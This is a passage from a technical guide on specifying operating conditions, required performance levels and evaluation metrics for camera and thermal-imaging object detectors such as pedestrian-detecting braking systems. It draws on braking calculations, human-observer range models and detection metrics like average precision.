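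A random sample lets testers estimate the overall failure rate, but it often misses rare conditions. A condition that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 74% chance of never appearing in a sample of 3,000. The condition frequencies in the model may also be wrong. Wiesbrock reports that even rough models did significantly better than combinatorial selection, although the experiments used a simple example.

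Target-recognition researchers have been working towards similar models since at least 2007, when Kahler and colleagues were aiming for a "real world" distribution of operating conditions. Stephens, Ross and colleagues used radar viewing angles to compare informed with uninformed sampling in *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance* (2024). They found that informed sampling could efficiently measure the effect of a mismatch between training and test conditions, even as the mismatch narrowed.

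A sensible programme would probably use a random sample to estimate the failure rate, a pairwise set to look for unexpected failures, and a hand-picked list of rare but dangerous situations. It should report the three results separately, because adding the dangerous cases to the random sample would make the detector look worse than it is in everyday use.

### What a thermal camera adds

The camera-fault table covers a car's visible-light camera, and a thermal camera needs a different list. Low light doesn't matter to a thermal camera. Windscreen distortion doesn't apply either, because ordinary glass blocks long-wave infrared and the camera has to be mounted outside, where it is more exposed to dirt. But the tester also needs to know what has happened to the scene over the past few hours, because that affects the temperatures the camera detects.

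Most of the conditions in the table below are adapted from *Infrared Measurements of Wheeled and Tracked Vehicles* (2011), the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's procedure for recording how vehicles look in the infrared. The table adds rain because the procedure calls for neutral weather.

| Factor | States or range |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Late night (from 4.5 hours after sunset to 1.5 hours before sunrise); early morning (1 to 2.5 hours after sunrise); mid-afternoon under a clear sky; evening (from 1.5 hours before sunset to half an hour after) |
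| Recent weather | Sunlight in watts per square metre, wind speed, and rainfall over the preceding hours |
| Target's engine | Off for 12 hours; idling after a half-hour warm-up; moving |
| Camera uniformity | Spread of the pixel readings when the whole view is at one temperature |

The same factors apply to a thermal camera used to detect boats in a harbour. A ferry's funnel is hot when the ferry has just docked but may have cooled after a night at its mooring. Rain cools and wets surfaces, so a shower can erase temperature differences built up over a sunny afternoon. Uniformity matters because the camera's sensing elements do not all respond alike, so two areas at the same temperature can appear different.

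Under the Army procedure, testers view an idling vehicle from eight directions and five heights at each of the four times of day, for a total of 160 views. The Army's night-vision directorate estimated that a complete description of one vehicle's infrared appearance would take about 18 million tests. Paint, dirt, cloud cover, nearby buildings and recent use all affect that appearance.

One measured quantity can stand in for many of these factors. The simplest is the average temperature of the target minus that of its immediate background. It fails for a car whose front half is 5 °C warmer than the road and whose back half is 5 °C cooler. The average difference is zero, although the car is plainly visible. The Army procedure therefore also gives a second measure:

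$$\Delta T_{\text{RSS}} = \sqrt{(\bar{T}_{\text{target}} - \bar{T}_{\text{background}})^2 + S^2}$$

Here S is the standard deviation of temperature across the target. For the half-warm car, S is 5 °C, so the result is also 5 °C.

Blackburn and colleagues call such summary quantities derived operating conditions. Testers can use them to check whether a set of images covers the full range from faint to obvious targets, if someone recorded the temperatures. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, distributes a database of infrared and visible images with weather data and the calculated temperature difference between each target and its background. However, a single number doesn't show how heat is distributed across the target, so a network trained on cars with warm bonnets may miss a car with a warm roof, even at the same contrast.

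### Physical units

A tester can't reliably reproduce "heavy fog", but can wait for fog with a visibility of 100 metres. BSI expresses fog as the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which a light beam loses 95% of its strength. If that range is V, the share of the beam that remains after a distance d is

$$t = 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

When visibility is 200 metres, 47% of the light remains after a 50-metre path, compared with only 22% when visibility is 100 metres. The crossing example in the previous section allows any visibility between those two values, so a supplier could make the test much easier by collecting most of the images when visibility is near 200 metres. The example's conditions row should also specify how to spread the tests over the range, or require the detector to pass at the lower end.

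BSI asks for rainfall in millimetres per hour, along with the period and area of the measurement. Steady rain at 6 mm per hour has the same ten-minute average as a one-minute burst at 60 mm per hour followed by nine dry minutes, but a camera would record very different images.

The list should also give light levels in numbers. BSI counts more than 2,000 lux as day, less than 1 lux as night, and anything in between as low light. The low-light band covers both a dim street and a bright office.

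Some conditions are hard to specify this way. BSI found it hard to define meaningful snowfall rates, so it grades snow by visibility, the distance a person can see, and counts less than 500 metres as heavy. Because visibility describes human sight, it applies directly only to visible-light cameras. The effect of fog on a thermal camera depends on droplet size, so two fogs with the same visibility may affect it differently. A requirement for a thermal camera should instead state how much radiation gets through in the camera's band.

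Many tools grade software degradations by severity from 1 to 5, but these levels can also be misleading. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) show that level 3 can mean quite different amounts of distortion, even within one tool. Two implementations of "Gaussian blur" do not match at the same level. Becker and colleagues propose publishing a measured difference between the clean and degraded images for each level. This makes levels easier to compare, but it doesn't show which real fog or dirty lens a level corresponds to.

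Degradations can be sorted by cause as well as appearance. Poor focus, motion and image processing can all cause blur, but a detector that handles one kind may fail on another. A list that includes blur without specifying its cause is therefore incomplete.

### Conditions taken from recordings

An operator with years of recordings can derive part of the list from them. The simplest way is to take the lowest and highest recorded values of each factor. But if the recordings contain a morning at −10 °C and a summer downpour, those limits also allow a downpour at −10 °C.

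Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, follow the shape of the data more closely. Each recorded condition gets a score that is highest at that exact condition and falls away with distance. For a new condition x, the method combines the scores α₁ to α_N from all N recordings:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

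If two recordings give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest are too far away to count, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the ODD if its total reaches a threshold.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on flight data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In one experiment, they removed a region from the data and checked whether the method would wrongly accept conditions from that region. It accepted 4.2% of them, while the smallest convex shape around the remaining data included 54.7%. Specifying which conditions were off limits cut the method's error to 0.55%.

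The method was much worse at recognising valid conditions that were missing from the recordings. With a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of conditions like those on record, it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part. The recorded flights left large areas of the known ODD uncovered.

A camera operator would have the same problem after two mild winters, when the recordings might contain no snow. The gap is likely to be larger if drivers switch the system off in bad weather, because the recordings then lack the conditions that most need testing. The derived ODD can also be too broad. If the camera ran for weeks with mud on the lens, the ODD will include a muddy lens even if the detector fails with one.

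Christensen and colleagues intend their method to support expert judgement, not replace it. Weather stations are one source for the missing cases. Their records contain no images of pedestrians, but decades of measurements can show how often snow falls on a route and how thick the fog gets.

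## Setting the required level of performance

The example requirement for a crossing used an illustrative figure of 95% of people found. A real buyer has to justify the number. They could work back from the accident the detector is meant to prevent, measure how well people do the same task, or use the models camera engineers use to predict how far away an observer can make out a target. Of these, only the accident calculation starts from the consequences of a miss, so it should normally set the minimum. Human performance and range models are more useful for judging whether a detector can reach that minimum.

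### Working back from the accident

A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 40 metres ahead. Automatic braking prevents a collision if the car decides to brake while its distance from the pedestrian is still at least

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

Here v is the speed, t the delay between the decision and full braking, a the deceleration, and m the gap the car should leave. The table assumes a delay of half a second, a gap of 2 metres, a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one, and a detector that processes 10 frames per second. These are plausible round numbers, not measurements.

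| Speed | Road | Car must decide by | Time to find the pedestrian | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | Dry | 22.7 m | 1.2 s | 12 |
| 50 km/h | Wet | 33.1 m | 0.5 s | 5 |
| 30 km/h | Dry | 11.1 m | 3.5 s | 34 |
| 30 km/h | Wet | 14.8 m | 3.0 s | 30 |

At 50 km/h on the wet road, the car covers 7 metres during the delay and 24 while braking. That leaves 7 of the 40 metres for finding the pedestrian. Slowing to 30 km/h gives the detector six times as long, so driving slower in rain may be a cheaper option than improving the detector.

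The answer depends heavily on the assumed grip. Vassilev and colleagues give a stopping distance of 51 metres on wet asphalt at 48 km/h, which would leave no frames in this example and slightly exceed even the 50-metre distance in the crossing requirement. A requirement should therefore record the deceleration behind its distances, so that someone knows to redo the calculation if the tyres or brakes later change.

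A late detection can still reduce the impact speed. If the detector finds the pedestrian half a second after the wet-road deadline, the car slows to about 23 km/h before it hits them. A buyer could reasonably set one level for detections in time to stop and a stricter one for detections in time to slow down.

So far the calculation gives a distance and a number of frames. The required detection rate depends on how many collisions the manufacturer will accept. Suppose drivers fail to brake for one in 1,000 pedestrians who step out like this, and the manufacturer accepts one collision per 100,000. The detector can then miss at most 1% of the pedestrians that drivers miss. Those pedestrians are probably harder to see than most, because they wear dark clothes or stand against low sun. A detector that finds 99% of all pedestrians may find a much smaller share of these, so the test set needs plenty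 of cases that drivers find difficult.

### Per frame and per encounter

If one detection is enough to trigger the brakes, and misses in different frames are independent, a detector that finds a pedestrian with probability p in each of n frames finds them at least once with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With p = 0.6 and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. A detector that misses the pedestrian in 40% of frames would seem good enough for the wet road.

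Independence is doing nearly all the work in that result. Each detector below finds pedestrians in 60% of frames.

| What lies behind the 60% | People found at least once in five frames |
|---|---|
| Everyone has a 60% chance in each frame, independently | 99% |
| A fifth of people are never found, and the rest have a 75% chance in each frame | 80% |
| Two-fifths of people are never found, and the rest are found in every frame | 60% |

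A faster camera doesn't fix this. At 30 frames per second, the car gets 15 frames, which raises the figure in the first row to 99.9999% but leaves the last row at 60%.

Real detectors probably fall somewhere between the extremes. Over half a second, the pedestrian's coat, the background, the fog and the dirt on the lens hardly change. Pai points out that successive images from a moving camera are correlated, and that a network of this kind has no memory and always produces the same output for the same image. Its misses are therefore correlated too.

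Braking on a single detection would also make the car stop for every false box. If 1% of frames contain a false pedestrian on the road, and these errors are independent, about 5% of five-frame sequences contain at least one. Requiring three detections out of five cuts that to about one in 100,000. False alarms can also persist, however, since a life-size figure on a poster is there in every frame. The three-of-five rule also requires a much better detector. If misses are independent, a detector that finds a pedestrian in 60% of frames passes the rule for only 68% of pedestrians, and reaching 99% takes a per-frame detection rate of about 90%.

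Pai makes the same trade for the taxiing aircraft. The system confirms a sign after six detections in 12 images. If misses are independent, the network can miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images and still meet the limit of two missed signs in 10,000. Pai tightens this to 10%. The one-detection rule worked out earlier would allow 49%.

Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false, but argues that it does no harm in setting the requirement as long as testers check the finished system on realistic, correlated sequences. This is true only if they check the limit per sign as well as the rate per image. A detector that misses the same 10% of signs in every image meets the per-image requirement but misses 1,000 signs in 10,000, 500 times the limit. Pai's list includes both requirements, but a buyer who copied only the per-image figure, which is easier to test, would have no protection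 against such a detector.

For the car, it is therefore better to set the level per encounter, requiring the detector to find at least 99% of pedestrians, each in three or more of the frames taken between 40 and 33 metres. The per-frame rate is still useful to developers because they can measure it on ordinary still images.

Whoever sets the required level must also decide how to divide the permitted misses among conditions. Pai suggests, as future work, splitting the allowed error between failures under abnormal inputs and ordinary failures. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in fog and the detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians in clear air. It could then miss about 10% in fog and still average about 1% overall, but pedestrians in fog would be twenty times as likely to be missed. Whether that is acceptable can't be calculated, but setting a separate level for each condition at least makes the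 choice explicit.

### What a person can see

Drivers already detect objects on the road, which suggests using human performance as the standard. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a testable rule: if degrading an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

The rule needs a measure of how much an image has changed. Software settings are a poor one, because making a dark photograph brighter can reveal a car and making a bright one brighter can hide it. Hu and colleagues instead define the visual change between an original image x and a degraded image x′ as

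$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image} \\ 1 - \text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing score that estimates how good the degraded image looks to a person. A VIF of 1 means the quality matches the original's. A separate score determines whether a person could notice the change.

There are two versions of the requirement. **Correctness-preservation** compares answers with the truth:

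$$m(\text{images with } \Delta_v \le t_c) \;\ge\; m(\text{original images})$$

Here m is a performance score, such as accuracy, and t_c is the largest visual change that leaves human accuracy intact. **Prediction-preservation** compares the network's answers on degraded images with its own answers on the originals:

$$s(\text{pairs with } \Delta_v \le t_p) \;\ge\; s(\text{pairs with } \Delta_v \le \varepsilon)$$

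Here s is the share of answers that stay the same, t_p is the corresponding human limit, and ε is a very small change to the image. The comparison uses images changed by ε because even a good network may not give identical answers after such a small change.

Prediction-preservation requires no labels, so it would suit an operator with thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings. But a network that is consistently wrong can pass it. Correctness-preservation has a milder form of this weakness, because it compares a network only with its own score on clean images. A buyer would need to add a minimum score.

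To find the limits, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online. Participants saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, then chose between "car" and "not car". A noise pattern shown between photographs removed any lingering impression, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The experiment tested eight degradations: colour shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. For each degradation, five people judged every image in 1,000 pairs of originals and degraded copies, which gave 80,000 answers for ImageNet, the main collection of photographs.

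The limit is the visual change at which human performance drops by a statistically significant amount. For frost, it was 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for prediction. People tolerated almost any amount of defocus blur (0.98 for correctness) but much less colour jitter (0.48). On CIFAR-10, a collection of low-resolution images, the correctness limit for frost was only 0.61, so a limit measured on one camera's images may not suit another's. A study with fewer participants would also tend to produce a higher limit and a stricter requirement, because a drop would have to be larger to be statistically significant.

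Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The test was strict enough to fail networks that lost little accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. The test adds a margin for statistical uncertainty, here about one percentage point, and requires the total loss to be zero or less, so even a network that truly lost nothing would fail about 95% of the time. Allowing a loss of two percentage points, for example, would have let ResNet-50 pass. Some failures were more serious, such as on the small images, where changes in contrast cut one network's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%.

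Hu and colleagues experimented only with classifying whole images. They say the definitions also apply to object detection, with average precision as the score, but leave those experiments to future work. Detection would need a different study, in which participants search for a pedestrian and mark the location. It would probably also need a different measure of image change, because a smear that hides one distant person might barely affect a measure taken over the whole picture, even though that person may be the only thing in it that matters.

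### Should a machine see whatever a person can?

Human performance is an appealing minimum requirement because, after an accident, a manufacturer would struggle to defend a system that missed someone any driver would have seen. It also gives testers a reason to include severe degradations. Hu and colleagues found that ImageNet-C, a popular set of artificially degraded photographs, does not cover the full range of frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise that humans can tolerate.

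But human ability has no fixed relation to danger. The rule can be too strict, since a driver may notice a pedestrian 200 metres away whom a detector could miss for several seconds without causing harm. It can also be too lenient. In fog so thick that people can see nothing, it requires nothing of the detector, although the car can still hit someone. The braking calculation is more useful there because it shows that the car should slow down.

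A contract that requires a detector to perform "as well as a human" also needs to specify the people, the time limit and the number of false alarms they may make. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) describes a 1969 experiment on recognising letters and numbers in which individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%. It also cites a 1995 study in which soldiers tended to respond as soon as they saw something, while civilians waited until they were sure. A standard based on the soldiers would allow more false alarms. Viewing time matters too, because recognising objects in a still photograph shown for a fifth of a second is harder than recognising them while watching a road through a windscreen.

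### Range models built around observers

Since the 1950s, military camera engineers have been predicting how likely an observer is to make out a target through a device. In 1958, John Johnson, a US night-vision researcher, related this chance to the finest pattern of light and dark bars that the observer could resolve through the same device. One light bar and one dark bar make a cycle. The more cycles of this pattern fit across the target, the more an observer can tell about it.

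Sjaardema and colleagues give N₅₀, the number of cycles at which a group of observers succeeds half the time at detection, recognition or identification. ACQUIRE, an updated model from 1990, measures the target in two dimensions instead of one, which accounts for part of the difference between the columns.

| Task | Johnson (1958) | ACQUIRE (1990) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 3.0 |
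| Identification | 6.4 | 6.0 |

For a target with N resolvable cycles across it, the probability of success with unlimited viewing time is

$$P = \frac{(N/N_{50})^{E}}{1 + (N/N_{50})^{E}}, \qquad E = 2.7 + 0.7\,\frac{N}{N_{50}}$$

A small thermal camera with 12-micrometre pixels and an 18-millimetre lens covers 6.7 centimetres per pixel at 100 metres. A cycle takes at least two pixels, so about seven cycles fit across a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, taking their size as the square root of their area, 0.92 metres. With ACQUIRE's values, an observer would have a 50% chance of detecting this person at 920 metres and of recognising them as a person at 230 metres. Halving either distance doubles the cycles and raises the chance to 94%. These are best-case figures for a perfect lens and a target that stands out strongly.

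At 40 metres, the distance in the braking example, 17 cycles fit across the pedestrian. If a detector with this camera misses people at 40 metres on a clear, cold night, resolution is unlikely to be the cause, so a sharper camera probably won't help.

The model is much less dependable in difficult scenes. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which the number of cycles needed for detection rose from 0.5 against a plain background to 2.5 against a cluttered one. At 2.5 cycles, the 920 metres falls to 276. Across 24 later infrared tests, the number needed ranged from 0.75 to 4.1. Sjaardema and colleagues also concluded in 2015 that no model accurately predicted detection in all kinds of bad weather, which seriously limits the use of these models in robustness requirements.

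Johnson's method has a deeper problem, because it considers only the finest bars that the observer can resolve. Two cameras might have the same limit, while one shows everything coarser than that limit in strong contrast and the other in faint grey. The Johnson criteria rate them equally. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the criteria fundamentally flawed for this reason. Their replacement, the Targeting Task Performance metric, adds up the useful contrast at every level of detail:

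$$V = \frac{A}{R}\int \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{target}}}{\text{CTF}(\xi)}}\;d\xi$$

A is the square root of the target's area and R its distance. C_target is the contrast between target and background, and ξ is the fineness of the bars. CTF(ξ) is the faintest contrast at which an observer using the camera can still see bars that fine. The sum includes only levels of detail where the target's contrast exceeds this threshold. Fog that halves the contrast therefore lowers V even if the finest visible bars hardly change. The result goes into a curve much like Johnson's:

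$$P = \frac{(V/V_{50})^{\beta}}{1 + (V/V_{50})^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta = 1.51 + 0.24\,\frac{V}{V_{50}}$$

V₅₀ has no standard value. Engineers have to measure it by experiment for each combination of camera, scene and target.

Both models predict what people will see. The contrast threshold includes the response of the human eye, and N₅₀ and V₅₀ come from experiments with observers. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) describes the US Army's model as an assessment of how well an ensemble of observers performs. A neural network has no eye, may use patterns that people ignore, and may fail on images that people find easy. A buyer who uses a detection range from either model as a requirement for a neural network assumes that the network behaves like an average observer.

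### When a network replaces the observer

Some researchers report that networks already outperform people at long range. *YOLOatr* (2025) describes a thermal detector with up to 99.6% accuracy at distances of up to 5 kilometres and calls the task prohibitive for human vision. Testing such a claim requires measuring how well human observers perform on comparable images.

Zhang, Martino and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization in Near Infrared and Long Wave*, did use observers. Eleven people searched 150 images for towers, with no time limit, and clicked on each tower they found. The Targeting Task Performance curve fitted their results well, with a V₅₀ of 6.7 for long-wave thermal images and 5.5 for near-infrared ones. For a typical tower, the fitted model predicted 50% detection at 1.37 kilometres in thermal images and 3.38 kilometres in near-infrared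 ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shorter thermal range mainly to Florida's humid air, which absorbed much of the heat radiation.

They then compared the thermal curve with a YOLOv4 detector they had trained on only 264 images, and concluded that the detector did better than people beyond about 1,100 metres when nothing obstructed the tower. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because it sets the detector's confidence score against the share of people who found the tower, and a confidence of 0.8 does not mean that the detector finds 80% of towers. The detector's average also covers only towers against clear sky. On the full set of driving sequences, it missed 49 of 157 towers, mostly those with trees or power cables around them. The comparison also left out false alarms, both by people and by the detector. The detector may well have an advantage in faint thermal images, but this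 study can't show how large it is.

Evidence from satellite images suggests that engineers can't adapt models of human performance to neural networks simply by applying a constant correction factor. In *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla (2019) simulated cameras with different lenses, trained networks on the images from each, and compared the networks' scores with a standard formula for how useful an image is to a human analyst. They concluded that human and machine interpretability differ significantly, and that the networks' performance was largely consistent across a range of conditions. However, they tested classification and image retrieval, and they retrained the networks for each camera. A detector used with a new camera without retraining could behave quite differently.

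A simpler approach is to replace the observer in the laboratory test. In the triangle orientation test, the observer sees a small triangle and reports which of four ways it points. Bijl and Valeton write in *Triangle orientation discrimination* that the task is easy, the results are free from observer bias, and the method suits automatic measurement. Observers can't just claim to see the pattern, as they can with bars, because each answer is either right or wrong. The test also predicts performance on real targets. *TOD Predicts Target Acquisition Performance for Staring and Scanning Thermal Imagers* used images from a 1998 NATO field trial in Italy and found that the distance at which observers were right 75% of the time was in a constant ratio to the triangle result, regardless of sensor type.

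In *Comparison for thermal imager performance assessment*, Wegner and Keßler (2024) asked whether a small neural network that classifies triangles could replace a full detector in assessing thermal imagers. They degraded triangle images and ordinary detection images with the same simulated blur and noise, varying the lens aperture, the size of the sensing elements and the noise level. They then compared the triangle network's precision with measures such as the mean average precision of YOLO detectors. *Thermal imager performance evaluation with recorded infrared images* (Wegner, Wiehn and Keßler, 2025) reports that the two kinds of network lost performance to a similar degree. In this follow-up study, a projector displayed infrared scenes to real thermal cameras. The researchers ranked the cameras once by the triangle network and once by YOLO to compare the rankings.

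If the agreement holds up, a buyer could use triangles to screen cameras quickly, before collecting thousands of labelled images. But the buyer couldn't use the triangle test to set the required level of performance. A buyer can infer little from a similar loss of performance about how many pedestrians a detector finds to begin with. The test also measures only the effect of the camera's blur and noise, so it doesn't cover pedestrians who are half hidden by a van or as warm as the wall behind them.

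Wegner and colleagues note that no standard technique exists for evaluating thermal cameras whose images go to an algorithm. Until one does, a buyer can measure a range curve for the detector itself. The buyer records people at a series of distances with the production camera, runs the detector at its working threshold, and finds the greatest distance at which it still meets the required level. For the car at 50 km/h on a wet road, that distance must exceed 33 metres in every condition in which the car still drives at that speed.

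## Choosing what to measure

To measure a detector's range, testers count the people it finds at its working threshold. Research papers usually report average precision instead, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. In bad weather, the count can fall sharply while average precision barely changes, so a buyer needs to know which measure a supplier is quoting.

### Average precision

Suppose a test contains five pedestrians, a detector returns six boxes, and fog lowers every confidence score by 40% but changes nothing else. The table lists the boxes from most to least confident, with precision and recall updated after each one.

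| Rank | Box | Score in clear air | Score in fog | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.95 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.90 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| 4 | False | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Correct | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 6 | False | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

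$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k} (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Here P_k and R_k are the precision and recall after the first k boxes. Each correct box raises recall by 0.2, so AP is 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) = 0.76. Benchmarks smooth the precision values first, but that hardly matters here. The false box at the bottom doesn't lower AP, because no correct box comes after it. As Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, AP is highest with the threshold at zero, so it can't help in choosing a threshold.

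Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over the K classes:

$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \text{AP}_c$$

The COCO version of mean average precision (mAP) averages over ten overlap thresholds, from an IoU of 0.5 to 0.95, while AP50 uses only 0.5. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) ran YOLOv8x on 5,000 photographs and got 0.532 with the COCO version and 0.698 with AP50. A requirement for "an mAP of 0.6" is ambiguous unless it names the version.

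Very different detectors can also have the same AP, a drawback that Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) list in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*. For example, a detector that finds half the targets with no false alarms has an AP of 0.5, as does one that finds every target but has false alarms as half of its detections at every confidence threshold.

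### What a fixed threshold does

Detection probability and false alarm rate describe the detector at one threshold:

$$P_d = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{FAR} = \frac{FP}{\text{images, hours or area searched}}$$

TP is the number of targets found, FN the number missed, and FP the number of false boxes. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector in the table finds four of the five pedestrians in clear air, with one false alarm. In fog it finds two. AP is 0.76 in both conditions because it depends only on the order of the boxes, which the fog did not change.

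Taylor and colleagues found a similar problem with real images. They set a threshold on clear-day images so that YOLOv8x missed 20% of objects. At night, the same threshold missed between 28% and 36%. Setting a new threshold for each night-time condition brought the miss rate back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any braking system. The detector would still have met a requirement that specified only the miss rate.

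*ContextShift* (2026) tested detectors after changing the context around objects and found that most of the lost objects had no sufficiently overlapping box at any score, so lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of them. AP does register missing boxes, so it is most misleading when the boxes are still there but their scores have fallen.

A single threshold also treats near and distant targets unequally. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) reports that detectors that take class names as free text required a threshold 3.7 times lower to find half of the small objects than to find half of the large ones. A detection probability therefore needs to be stated with a distance or target size.

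The overlap rule also penalises small position errors heavily when targets are small. If two boxes of the same size are w pixels wide and offset horizontally by d pixels, their IoU is (w − d)/(w + d). A two-pixel error therefore fails the 0.5 rule for any box narrower than six pixels. With the small thermal camera in the previous section, a person half a metre wide appears narrower than six pixels beyond about 125 metres. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied thermal images of people taken from drones. Among boxes that failed the 0.5 rule and had no other person nearby to confuse the match, 84% were correct by a measure based mainly on the distance between centres. *Dense Nested Attention Network for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2021) also uses a limit on the distance between centres. Such a limit is probably the better rule for distant thermal targets.

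Some researchers prefer a single score that still depends on the threshold. The localisation-recall-precision error, which both Oksuz and colleagues and Kuzucu and colleagues recommend, is

$$\text{LRP} = \frac{FP + FN + \sum_{i}(1 - q_i)}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where q_i rises from 0 for a box that barely passes the overlap rule to 1 for a perfect fit. Lower is better. If every correct box in the table has a q of 0.6, the error at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 0.60 in clear air to 0.76 in fog. This makes it a better score than AP for comparing detectors as people will use them. But it counts a missed pedestrian and a false alarm as equally bad, which few buyers would accept.

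### Absolute and relative scores

A requirement can set an absolute level, such as finding 55% of pedestrians in fog, or a relative one, such as keeping 80% of the clear-weather score. The usual formulas come from Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, who applied 15 software degradations to photographs at five levels each. They average the score P over all N_c degradations and N_s levels to get the mean performance under corruption (mPC), then divide by the score on clean images:

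$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{N_c N_s}\sum_{c=1}^{N_c}\sum_{s=1}^{N_s} P_{c,s}, \qquad \text{retained performance} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

The ratio has several names, and some researchers report the loss in performance instead. The table shows both measures for two invented detectors, A and B. In clear air, A detects 80% of pedestrians and B detects 60%. In fog, A detects 60% and B detects 51%.

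| Name | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained performance, relative performance under corruption, or Weather Robustness Index | degraded ÷ clean | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Percentage drop | (clean − degraded) ÷ clean, sometimes with gains counted as zero | 25% | 15% |
| Relative corruption error | (clean − degraded) ÷ clean | 0.25 | 0.15 |

As in the rain example in the first section, A finds more pedestrians in fog even though B looks more robust on every line. A contract that required only 80% retained performance would accept B and reject A. A's supplier could then pass by making the detector worse, since lowering its clear-air score to 0.75 would raise the ratio to 80% without any more pedestrians being found in fog. With an absolute minimum score of 0.55 in fog, A would pass, B would fail, and neither supplier would gain by lowering the clear-air score.

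Published results show the same reversal. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained detectors on clear days and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Faster R-CNN retained 80% of its mAP, which they class as "moderately robust", and YOLO11m retained 75%, which they class as "moderately weak". Yet YOLO11m had the higher average mAP in the bad conditions, at 0.509 against 0.450. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework*, degraded thermal images with noise, blur and similar faults. Of the six networks they compared, their own scored best on the degraded images, but three others had a lower relative corruption error.

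Ratios can also rise when the loss stays the same. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a stronger feature network, its clean score on COCO rose from 0.363 to 0.413 and its degraded score from 0.182 to 0.234. Both versions lost 0.18, but retained performance rose from 50% to 57%. Retained performance also depends on the test images. The weaker version retained 60% on a collection of simple photographs and 33% on street scenes with many small objects, so a result from one collection can't replace a test on another.

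Relative scores are still useful for diagnosis. More foggy training images might help a detector that finds 55% of pedestrians in fog and 95% in clear air, but they are unlikely to help much if the clear-air figure is only 58%.

**Effective robustness** answers a question that researchers ask more often than buyers. Detectors that do better on clean images usually do better on shifted ones too, so a new design may score higher in bad conditions only because it is better everywhere. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, collected photographs of bad weather together with sketches, paintings and other unusual pictures. They fitted a line to 11 older detectors and measured how far each detector lies above or below it:

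$$\text{ER} = \text{mAP}_{\text{shifted}} - 0.45 \times \text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}$$

DETR scored 0.420 on clean images and 0.171 on shifted ones, so its effective robustness is 0.171 − (0.45 × 0.420) = −0.018. A basic Faster R-CNN scored 0.374 and 0.164, which gives −0.004. DETR therefore has lower effective robustness, although it scored higher on shifted images. Effective robustness is unsuitable for a contract because the slope of 0.45 depends on the detectors chosen to fit the line, so a supplier's result could change without any change to its product.

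### Averages over conditions and classes

An average over conditions can hide a complete failure in one of them. *WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) tested thermal pedestrian detectors on images degraded in 14 ways by software. One version of Faster R-CNN had a mean AP50 of 0.564, but it scored 0.924 on slightly warped images and zero on images with reduced contrast. The mean can also favour the wrong detector. Of two other versions, one averaged 0.758 and the other 0.710, but at reduced contrast the first scored 0.143 and the second 0.515. Thermal images often have little contrast, so a buyer might well prefer the second.

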